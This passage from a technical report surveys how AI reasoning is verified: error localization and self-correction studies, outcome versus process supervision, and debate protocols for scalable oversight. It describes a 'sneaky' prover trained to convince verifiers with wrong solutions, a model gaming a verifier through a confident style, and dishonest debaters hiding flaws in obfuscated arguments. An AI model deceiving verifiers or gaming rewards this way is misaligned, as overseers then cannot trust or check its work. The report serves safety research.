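But a false alarm can do more harm when the verifier discards unfinished work. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had verifiers score partial solutions and continued only the best-scoring ones. This beat repeated sampling when each method produced one finished solution per problem, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. With 32 solutions per problem, it did worse than repeated sampling, by as much as 46 points on problems at a difficulty level left out of training.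 The verifiers had often discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer.

Very long tasks are hardly possible without correction along the way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. Their system sampled each move repeatedly until one candidate was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

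1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, and a lead of four leaves about one in 100 million. The system finished the puzzle without an error. It had no separate verifier, since the vote on each move replaced the occasional wrong move. Voting works only when no wrong answer is more common than the right one, so it would not correct an error if most of the votes came from the same misreading.

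### Going back to the right place

Resuming an AI agent's run is harder than resuming a calculation because the agent may have changed files along the way. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves the agent's context and its files at every step. They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks. On the engineering tasks, a program told the agent after each failed submission which requirement it had failed first. The agent then did one of three things:

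| Response to a failure | Engineering tasks completed | Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue from the current state | 62% | 79% |
| Start again, with notes on earlier failures | 78% | 71% |
| Resume from a checkpoint that the agent chooses, with notes | 88% | 83% |

Starting again can fail, as it did in one task run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The agent had repaired a software library, then ran a program that overwrote files the agent was supposed to preserve. Starting again restored the files but lost the repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. Resuming from just before the agent ran the program kept both the files and the repairs.

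The agent also needs the right files and notes. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's context but not its files, it completed 44% of the engineering tasks, fewer than when it just continued. Without notes on the abandoned attempt, it completed 51%. The notes differed between starting again and resuming, so the choice of checkpoint may not explain the whole ten-point gain. The system can't undo anything outside the agent's own folder, such as an order for 80 rolls that has already gone out.

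The point to resume from doesn't have to be exact, because going back three steps too far only means redoing three steps, whereas going back one step too few leaves the error in place. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, therefore have a model first pick a range of suspect steps, then choose the latest checkpoint in that range where the obstacle is absent. A rough location is often enough for this, and Deng and colleagues found rough locations much easier to get than exact ones.

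### Whether models can find their own first error

All these calculations assume that someone or something other than the model judges the output or locates the mistake. Early evidence suggested that a language model could not locate mistakes in its own work. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in 53% of cases.

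Tyen and colleagues then tested repair separately. They cut each solution off just before the mistake, had PaLM 2 rewrite the faulty step until it came out different, and let it finish the solution. The model received no explanation of the mistake. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while resuming from a random step fixed between 5% and 22%. They concluded that the bottleneck was finding mistakes rather than correcting them, although more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle even when the true location was used.

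Samanta and colleagues' 2026 experiments found more favourable results for localization. They tested eight open-weight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model wrote its solution one step per paragraph. If a check against the answer key found the answer wrong, the model named its first faulty step, and the system deleted that step and everything after it. The model then continued from the remaining steps, and this process could repeat for up to ten rounds.

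For comparison, they joined the steps of the same solutions into continuous text and asked the model to quote the words where the error began. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| Method | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| First answer | 51% |
| Most common of ten answers, with no verdict | 59% |
| Outside verdict, error located in continuous text | 67% |
| Outside verdict, error located in separate steps | 72% |

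With separate, numbered steps, the gain over the first answer ranged from 15 to 31 percentage points. Part of their advantage over continuous text came from fewer failed attempts to locate an error. With continuous text, 27% of attempts failed, for example because the quotation didn't match the solution, and each failure used up a round. With numbered steps, fewer than 1% failed. Where both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters placed the error too late 25% of the time with steps and 30% without. Smaller models showed no clear difference.

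The experiment doesn't show how much the location contributed, because no model restarted from scratch with the same outside verdict. The verdict alone probably produced some of the gain. With ten tries and a perfect verdict on each, random guessing gets 94% of four-option questions right. The models fixed 56% of their wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but only 32% on the mathematics problems without answer options. Resuming generated only 30% less text than full restarts would have, because the solutions were short and the errors tended to come early.

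### When the model supplies its own verdict

Without the outside check, the models fixed 11% of their wrong answers, compared with 42% with it, and spoiled 4% of their right ones. Samanta and colleagues then tried a more careful check, in which the model writes questions about its solution and answers each one without seeing the solution. They also tried passing the model's written reasons on to the next attempt. For the largest model in each family, the gains over the first answer, in percentage points, were:

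| Method | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | GPT-OSS 120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside verdict and own location | 15.0 | 14.6 | 18.5 |
| Own verdict and location | 3.0 | 1.5 | 12.0 |
| Own verdict and location, with reasons passed on | 3.9 | 3.7 | 22.2 |
| Own criticism, then a full restart | 0.2 | 0.0 | 19.8 |

Llama and Qwen lost most of the gain when they had to supply the verdict themselves. GPT-OSS did best with its own verdict and reasons, but it may partly have been solving the problems again, since its checks averaged about 10,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 500 for its first solutions. GPT-OSS scored only 2.4 points lower with a full restart and written criticism, a difference that could be chance, so knowing where the error was may have added little.

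### Detection, localization and correction

Detection was the largest obstacle for most of these models, since replacing their own verdict with a perfect one raised the share of wrong answers they fixed from 11% to 42%. Some of the remaining failures came from localization. About a third of the locations came after the first error, so the error stayed in place and resuming was much less likely to succeed. In the rest, the models failed at correction. Continuing from a sound beginning takes the same abilities as solving the problem in the first place, as Samanta and colleagues point out, so a model that doesn't know how to do step 4 gains little from learning that step 4 is wrong.

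A model can fail to detect an error even when it has the knowledge to recognise it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to errors in their own output and to errors from outside. It reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that the models could correct in someone else's work but not in their own. Adding a word such as "However" after the error made them more likely to correct it.

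A model can also correct an error without detecting it, by solving the problem again. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, flagged only 10% of its wrong answers to school problems but fixed 29% when asked to check and correct them. It fixed only 13% when it was also given the error location it had named itself. GPT-3.5 also did worse with its own locations, but a DeepSeek model made 8 corrections out of 30 with them, up from 5 without. Li concludes that such hints hurt every model. The DeepSeek result contradicts this, but the other results show that an unreliable location can be worse than none.

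Other experiments test correction on its own by supplying good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a model with access to nearly complete correct answers gave the feedback, but the solvers still fell short of the accuracy they should have reached. Most of the remaining errors came from failing to use the feedback, rather than from flaws in it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives examples of a small model identifying a multiplication mistake and then repeating it. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead uses the errors a model locates as starting points for further training.

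Outside feedback helps when a model can't tell from its own answer what is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a user's comment on the original response. On naturally occurring examples, the comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

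## Training a model on verdicts or on located errors

Training can stop a model from repeating a mistake, while repairing an output fixes only that instance. When reinforcement learning uses outcome supervision, each attempt gets a single reward, usually for a correct final answer, and it isn't obvious which steps contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Process supervision makes the problem easier by rewarding each step separately.

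### How one reward reaches every step

The usual training methods for reasoning models don't identify which steps made a solution right or wrong. In GRPO, one of the most common, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token in a solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* points out that all the tokens in a solution get the same credit, whatever they contributed.

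Suppose a model writes four solutions to the bakery problem, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Ignoring differences in length, training pushes the lines as follows:

| Line | Right solutions with it | Wrong solutions with it | Net push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 × 20 = 240 rolls baked | 2 | 2 | 0 |
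| The café takes 40 rolls in all | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| The café takes 40 rolls for each branch | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| The staff's 30 rolls are a sixth of the total | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a model misreads a problem but multiplies correctly, and so gets the wrong answer. Training on the verdict alone penalizes the multiplication as much as the misreading. Correct solutions also contain the multiplication, so their rewards cancel its penalty, while the penalty for the misreading remains. Many samples can therefore substitute for locating the error, much as the debugging tool Tarantula finds suspect lines of code by comparing failing and passing tests.

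The comparison is noisy. The false remark about a sixth didn't affect any answer, but it was penalized because it happened to appear in a wrong solution. In the next group it might appear in a right one and be rewarded. With 100 times as many solutions, the total penalty for the misreading becomes 100 times as large, while random effects like this one grow only about tenfold because they partly cancel. For the same reason, outcome supervision never teaches the model to stop making false remarks that don't affect the answer.

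If all four solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more is wrong adds little information.

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analyzes a theoretical case in which a solution has H steps and an untrained model gets each one right half the time. The model needs 2^H attempts on average to produce one correct solution, or about a million for 20 steps. If a verifier can identify the correct beginning of a failed solution and training rewards that part, the number of samples needed grows only roughly as H log H, because the model can learn the steps in order. Developers can avoid the most extreme sample requirements by training on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

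### Estimating a step's value by sampling

Final verdicts can also produce a separate score for each step. The value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there. Developers estimate it by having the model finish the solution many times. With made-up numbers for the bakery solution:

| Continue from | Right answers in 20 attempts | Estimated value | Change |
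| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The problem alone | 12 | 0.60 | |
| The end of step 1 | 13 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| The end of step 2 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| The end of step 3 | 13 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| The end of step 4 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.60 |
| The end of step 5 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The misreading in step 4 stands out, even though nobody has judged any step. One attempt still succeeded after it, perhaps because the model reread the problem. The other changes could easily be due to chance, since an estimate near 0.6 from 20 attempts has a standard error of about 0.11. Distinguishing 0.60 from 0.55 would take roughly 800 attempts from each point.

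A correct step can have a low value if it uses a difficult method that the model usually fails to carry out. The same step would have a higher value with a stronger model.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that training should reward each step's advantage, meaning the change in value at that step. Rewarding the value itself can teach the model the wrong method.

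For example, suppose a two-step problem can be solved by method A or method B, and the model that supplies the attempts picks each equally often. Method A works half the time when this model chooses the second step, but one particular second step always works. Method B works 90% of the time whatever the second step is. The starting value is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.7.

| | Value after step 1 | Value after the best step 2 | Sum of values | Sum of changes |
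| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Method B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |

Rewarding the values favours method B, although method A can succeed every time. Rewarding the changes in value favours the method that ends with the highest value, because the changes always add up to the final value minus the starting value.

### Why early steps are hard to judge

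A final verdict carries less information about a step the further that step is from the end. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models this with a number η, the largest share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that survives each later step. After k more steps, at most η^k of the difference remains. A million final verdicts are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of verdicts when η is 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

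Sampling many attempts from the same point helps less than it seems to if their results are correlated. Emadi shows that if any two results have a correlation of 0.1, even unlimited attempts are equivalent to at most ten independent ones.

Final verdicts fail to distinguish a good early step from a bad one when both lead to nearly the same success rate, so a single mistake of this kind barely lowers the current model's success rate. But the effects of many such mistakes can add up over a long task, and an early choice may matter more once the model gets better at the later steps.

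### How much more data final verdicts need

Jia and colleagues' main result is that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. To see how totals can be enough, suppose a coffee and a roll cost $5, a coffee and a cake cost $7, and a tea and a roll cost $4. A tea and a cake must then cost $7 + $4 − $5 = $6. These totals don't determine the price of a coffee, but they do show that the tea and roll is the cheapest order. Similarly, a model can learn which solutions are best from scores for whole solutions, without anyone knowing exactly how much each step contributed.

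The method fits a reward to every step so that the rewards in each recorded solution add up to that solution's total reward, then trains on the fitted rewards. The proof assumes that the set of recorded solutions is fixed and that each situation includes everything that affects what happens next, as a chess position nearly does.

The data must also cover the steps that the trained model will take. Jia and colleagues measure this with C, the largest ratio between how often the trained model takes some step in some situation and how often the data contain it. The number of solutions their bound requires grows in proportion to C and to the cube of the number of steps. This was a large improvement on earlier analyses, which depended on the ratio for whole solutions. If the trained model is twice as likely as the data to make each of 20 particular choices, a whole solution made of those choices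 can be 2^20, or about a million, times rarer in the data, even though C might be only 2.

The theorem holds for language models, but it may be of little use because C may be very large. Many chess games can reach the same position, but a language model's situation is all the text so far, which few other solutions will share. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a popular training method, that covering the steps then amounts to covering whole solutions. Emadi places long reasoning outside the theorem's useful range for this reason.

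The same research group later studied models that collect their own data during training (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*). They found that outcome supervision is again nearly as efficient as process supervision if a similar coverage condition holds. But they also constructed two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed depends on d, the number of features that determine the reward. That number grows with the square of d under process supervision and exponentially with d under outcome supervision. In these problems, learning from the total reward alone is as hard as a known search problem in which nearly every guess gets the same score.

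Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), makes a more specific claim against outcome supervision. It considers training a verifier to judge solutions of n steps, rather than training a model to write them. According to Guo's theorem, learning from final verdicts takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels. This is about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 22 times as many for 100 steps.

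The claim depends on what Guo calls chain non-redundancy, meaning that models can give the same distribution of final answers while reasoning differently. Guo imagines n models that are equally accurate overall, each with one step where it makes twice as many errors as usual. Step labels show directly which step is weak, whereas a learner given only final verdicts has to search for it. If the answers determine the reasoning, step labels lose this advantage.

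Guo's proof doesn't establish the n/ln n ratio. It derives the ratio from two error bounds, one for each kind of supervision, but both contain the same factor of n, which cancels in the comparison and leaves at most a logarithmic difference. The measurement in the thesis is better evidence. On competition mathematics problems with about 14 steps on average, outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the step labels.

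Guo's theorem, if correct, doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues. As Guo points out, a ratio of n/ln n fits within their polynomial factors, which for 20 steps could be as large as 20³, or 8,000. But needing five times as much data can be decisive for a developer who has to pay for labels.

Jia and colleagues' result is most useful where different attempts pass through the same intermediate situations, as in a game or a task with a few standard tools. Guo's result concerns verifiers and applies when solutions can reach the same answer by different reasoning. Long, one-off arguments don't meet the coverage condition, and they can't be scored by simply adding up step rewards, because one false step can ruin the whole argument.

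### What the experiments found

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known early comparison, using models based on GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems, stopping at the first error in each. The researchers then trained a process-supervised reward model on the step labels and an outcome-supervised one on final answers, and used each to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 73%, compared with 64% for the outcome-supervised model and 61% for choosing the most common answer.

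The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained these on identical solutions with three kinds of feedback: step labels from their large process-supervised model, a single verdict from that model on each solution, and a check of the final answer alone. Step labels worked best, followed by the single verdicts. Neither the verdicts nor the answer checks located errors, but the large model could reject a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the answer check could not. So part of the advantage of process supervision over answer checking came from better verdicts, and the rest from locating the error.

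An earlier study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), found that both methods gave similar final-answer accuracy on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues, who found a much larger difference, attribute the disagreement to scale, because in their data a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. They did not use their reward models to train the model that writes the solutions, so their experiment shows only which kind of feedback produces a better reward model.

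### Restarting at the step the model blames

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* uses self-localization to train the model that writes the solutions. Several of its authors had also studied self-localization at answer time. Its method, SRPO, needs only final verdicts from outside the model. The model first writes four solutions from the beginning. It then takes a failed solution, identifies the first wrong step and writes four new continuations from just before that step. The continuations share everything before the restart, so any difference in their rewards must come from what the model wrote after it, and training changes only the probabilities of those later tokens.

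Their theory shows why choosing where to restart could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Let p be the share of points the model reaches where a different next step would be clearly better. If p is 0.1 and the better step raises the chance of success by 0.5, restarting at random points gives an average possible gain of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0.5 when restarting only at the useful points. Measuring an effect ten times smaller with the same relative precision takes 10² = 100 times as many samples. In general, restarting only at the useful points reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p².

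The guaranteed improvement from each training update also grows in proportion to 1/p, and with the theorem's constants it is about five times as large when p is 0.1. These results assume an oracle that always recognises a useful point. They also don't count the questions put to the oracle, about ten for each useful point found.

The measured gains were smaller and less even. The researchers trained two models on 400 competition mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO scored best on seven with Qwen 2.5 14B and on six with OLMo 3 7B. Some of the results for Qwen, averaged over three training runs, were:

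| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Restart at a random step | Restart at the blamed step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step general knowledge) | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |

No method improved Qwen's results on the kind of problem it had trained on. On CommonsenseQA and physics, random restarts produced most of the gain, so the location of the error added relatively little. The physics scores also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 12 to 13 points for the two restart methods. The OLMo results are stronger evidence that the location mattered, because random restarts did much worse than GRPO on several benchmarks and restarts at the blamed step did better.

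SRPO's clearest benefit was in programming, where it reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times as fast, while random restarts gave no speed-up. The evaluation used the 383 training problems with different test cases, so it doesn't show how well the skill carries over to new problems.

Imperfect localization probably explains part of the gap between this speed-up and the theoretical saving. In solutions of about 17 steps, only about half of the restarts came at or before the step that Claude Opus 4.5 identified as the failure. At least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time after these restarts, compared with 16.3% when the restart came too late.

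### Prover-verifier games

Training on verdicts can also change how a model explains its work. In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) scores each one without locating or explaining any errors. If clear solutions tend to score higher, training makes the prover more likely to write clearly as well as to answer correctly.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained the prover in two roles. It earned a high reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the new solutions, using the known answers as labels. The verifier learned from the sneaky solutions which convincing features were unreliable,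 so the helpful prover gained less from relying on them.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check each solution also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. Rewarding only right answers made the solutions harder for people to check, but it improved the prover's accuracy about twice as much.

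People got worse at judging the sneaky solutions during the same training. The method therefore produces both a model that is easier to check and one that is better at deceiving people, and developers have to be sure which one they are using. The method also needs an answer key to decide which role's reward a solution earns and to retrain the verifier.

A verifier can train a model without an answer key if no proof can make it accept a wrong answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must divide the left side, so none can be larger than 6. A simple program can check this, and its accept-or-reject verdicts are enough to train the model further. But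 the model must already produce some valid proofs, for the same reason that GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues applied a similar idea to proofs in ordinary language, using scores from their DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier to train a model that writes proofs. The model was also rewarded for assessing its own proof accurately, so it could get a higher reward by admitting a flaw than by hiding it. As the proofs became harder to judge, the researchers ran the verifier many times to label new examples, then retrained it on them. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof writer received only scores, but the verifier that produced them had also been trained on whether its reasons were right.

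### What more samples can't fix

More samples reduce random error in the rewards, but not systematic error. Suppose every café in the training problems has only one branch. "40 rolls for each branch" and "40 rolls in all" then always lead to the same answer, so the misreading earns full reward. Estimating step values doesn't help, however many samples are used, because attempts that continue from the misreading succeed as often as those that continue from the correct reading.

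Outcome supervision can teach a model sound steps when right answers depend closely on them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that, in such cases, a verifier trained only on final verdicts must also learn about the steps. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-supervised reward models learned to approximate step-by-step feedback, but they expect outcome and step-by-step feedback to agree more in mathematics than in other subjects.

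When the connection is looser, a model can learn shortcuts. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) gives memorised patterns and superficial cues as examples. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) argues that step rewards work by ruling out such shortcuts, not just by giving feedback more often.

A verifier that accepts flawed work because it looks right creates a similar problem. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of plainly written wrong answers, and 60% of wrong answers in a confident textbook style. If a model writes plainly and is right 30% of the time, the verifier accepts 0.27 + 0.14 = 41% of its attempts. If the model switches to the confident style and is right only 20% of the time, the verifier accepts 0.18 + 0.48 = 66%. Training will favour the confident style, and more reliably so with more samples.

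Step labels prevent this only if the judge who supplies them recognises the flaw. A judge who finds "40 rolls for each branch" plausible will reward step 4 too.

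## Debate and other protocols that split a question into parts

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI system looks for flaws in another's answer, so a human judge only has to check the objections. Training rewards the winner, which should teach the first system to find real flaws and the second to give answers without any.

Most of the theory concerns recursive debate. The defender breaks its answer into subclaims that together imply it, and the attacker picks one to challenge. They repeat this with the challenged subclaim until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check, and the judge's verdict on it decides the whole debate.

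*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. The attacker says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step, and the attacker disputes a step that calls a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number and never reads the rest of the code.

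Recursive debate is the halving search from earlier in the report, with the attacker's choices in place of a verifier's verdicts. An argument of about a million steps shrinks to a single step after 20 halvings. But recursive debate needs an attacker that can locate errors, because the attacker has to choose the half with the flaw every time. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, it reaches the flaw in only 12% of debates. If it knows only that the conclusion is wrong and has to guess, it reaches the flaw about once in a million debates.

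In the original theory, Irving and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the flawed half. Under that assumption, they proved that a judge who can only follow short arguments can settle questions whose full argument is exponentially long.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose a defender's argument that a bridge design is safe depends on all 100 of its subclaims, and one is false. Both debaters have seen a simulation in which the bridge falls down, so they know the conclusion is wrong, but the simulation doesn't show which subclaim is false.

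The attacker can only pick one of the 100 subclaims at random to challenge, so it wins 1% of the time. It would need about 300 debates for a 95% chance of challenging the false subclaim at least once. If the defender splits each subclaim into another 100, picking at random succeeds in one of every 10,000 debates.

A defender with 100 true subclaims would win every debate, so honesty raises the defender's success rate only from 99% to 100%. An unreliable judge makes this difference harder to detect. If the judge rules wrongly on 2% of subclaims, the honest defender loses 2% of debates and the dishonest one loses about 3%. Telling those rates apart reliably would take around 4,000 debates with each kind of defender.

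The attacker could instead tell the judge that there is a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest attacker can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge can't tell which attacker is right. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Either way, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is too unlikely to worry about, and another who thinks a flaw is likely but can't find it. Checking a single step doesn't help much, because every step of a sound argument is right and almost every step of the flawed one is too.

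The problem resembles knowing that a number is composite without knowing its factors, but an obfuscated argument doesn't require special mathematics. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building one in formal logic. Take the false claim "the bridge is safe", and a statement that seems as likely to be true as false, such as "the north pier carries more weight than the south pier". The defender then makes two claims:

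- The north pier carries more weight.
- If the north pier carries more weight, the bridge is safe.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false. It is the second if the north pier does carry more weight, and the first if it doesn't. Nobody knows which, so each has a 50% chance of being the false one. The defender can split each claim again in the same way, using new statements that are equally likely to be true or false. That gives four claims, and exactly one is still false. After seven rounds there are 128, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

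In ordinary language the recipe is looser. The defender looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the defender's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it.

### Debates between people about physics

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem while testing debate with people, who argued about physics questions before judges who knew little physics. At first the dishonest debaters used simpler tactics, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters evaded questions, so the new format made both sides state explicit claims and objections. Others used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later, once they knew which one helped, so the researchers added cross-examination. With AI debaters, the organisers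 would save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent could later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. In the human version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after all these changes. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build one for every physics question they studied. At the early branches it wasn't clear which half of the argument contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

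The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half the argument had been written out. At the level where the judge had to rule, the two sides often differed only slightly, and their largest disagreement was roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

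It is less clear how hard these flaws would be for a fresh expert to find. A commenter on the post asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, and the answer was "not systematically". There is also little later evidence on how common the problem is. Irving has written that experiments since then, with or without debate, were too underpowered in various ways to detect it.

The honest debater could open a second debate about whether the argument looks obfuscated. This might sometimes work, since a proof built around an unknown factor looks quite different from a normal proof. But an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many physics problems and feel that this approach makes things messy. That may be a good reason to distrust the argument, but the expert can't easily break that reason into steps for a judge to check.

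### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by giving up recursion. The defender has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, so the attacker can check every line instead of guessing which unwritten part contains the flaw. The honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

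In the bridge example, the defender writes out all 100 subclaims in enough detail to check, and the attacker reads them all and reports the false one. If an argument has a million steps, the defender has to write every step, and the attacker may have to check them all. In the programming example, the defender would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection. The human judge still has little to read, but the two AI systems lose the main reduction in work that recursive debate offered, which came from writing out only the part in dispute.

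Barnes and Christiano had already noted in 2020 that anyone able to check that many steps doesn't need a complicated debate, and could run a model trained to imitate a human checker over the whole proof. According to a reply under their post, a similar suggestion is close to how debate would probably work in practice, but is limited to questions whose arguments are short enough to write down.

### Giving probabilities instead of picking a flaw

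Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion and changes what the attacker has to do. The prover defends an answer and splits it into subclaims, as before. Its opponent, the estimator, doesn't have to pick out a false subclaim. It only says how likely each one is to be true, and the prover has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with its answer.
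2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and fixed rules work out whether the original claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If the prover said "too low", it earns this number minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed.
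5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the protocol repeats steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it, and the human verdict replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Step 4 tests whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. For example, an estimator contradicts itself if it gives the bridge a 10% chance of being safe but gives every subclaim a 100% chance of being true.

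In the bridge debate, the estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the bridge no chance of being safe. The prover has to say which of the 99% estimates is wrong and in which direction, but it doesn't know either. If it picks a subclaim at random and says "too low", it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so the estimator defeats the false argument without finding the flaw.

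### When small doubts overturn a true conclusion

A dishonest estimator can try the same reply when the bridge is safe and all 100 subclaims are true. It again gives each subclaim a probability of 99% and concludes that the bridge is unsafe. Now the prover knows that each probability is too low, but only by 0.01, so pointing this out earns almost nothing.

The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if the argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for every ε and however the mistakes are related. When ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims lead to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

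If all 100 subclaims have to be true, ρ is 100, because an estimator can make the conclusion certainly false by giving each subclaim a 1% chance of being the one mistake. If ten subclaims each prove the conclusion alone, ρ is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an intermediate example, in which the claim is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and eight of the 12 studies do. Two of the eight must be wrong to overturn the majority. An estimator that declares a random pair of them wrong gives each a 25% chance of error and makes the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 4.

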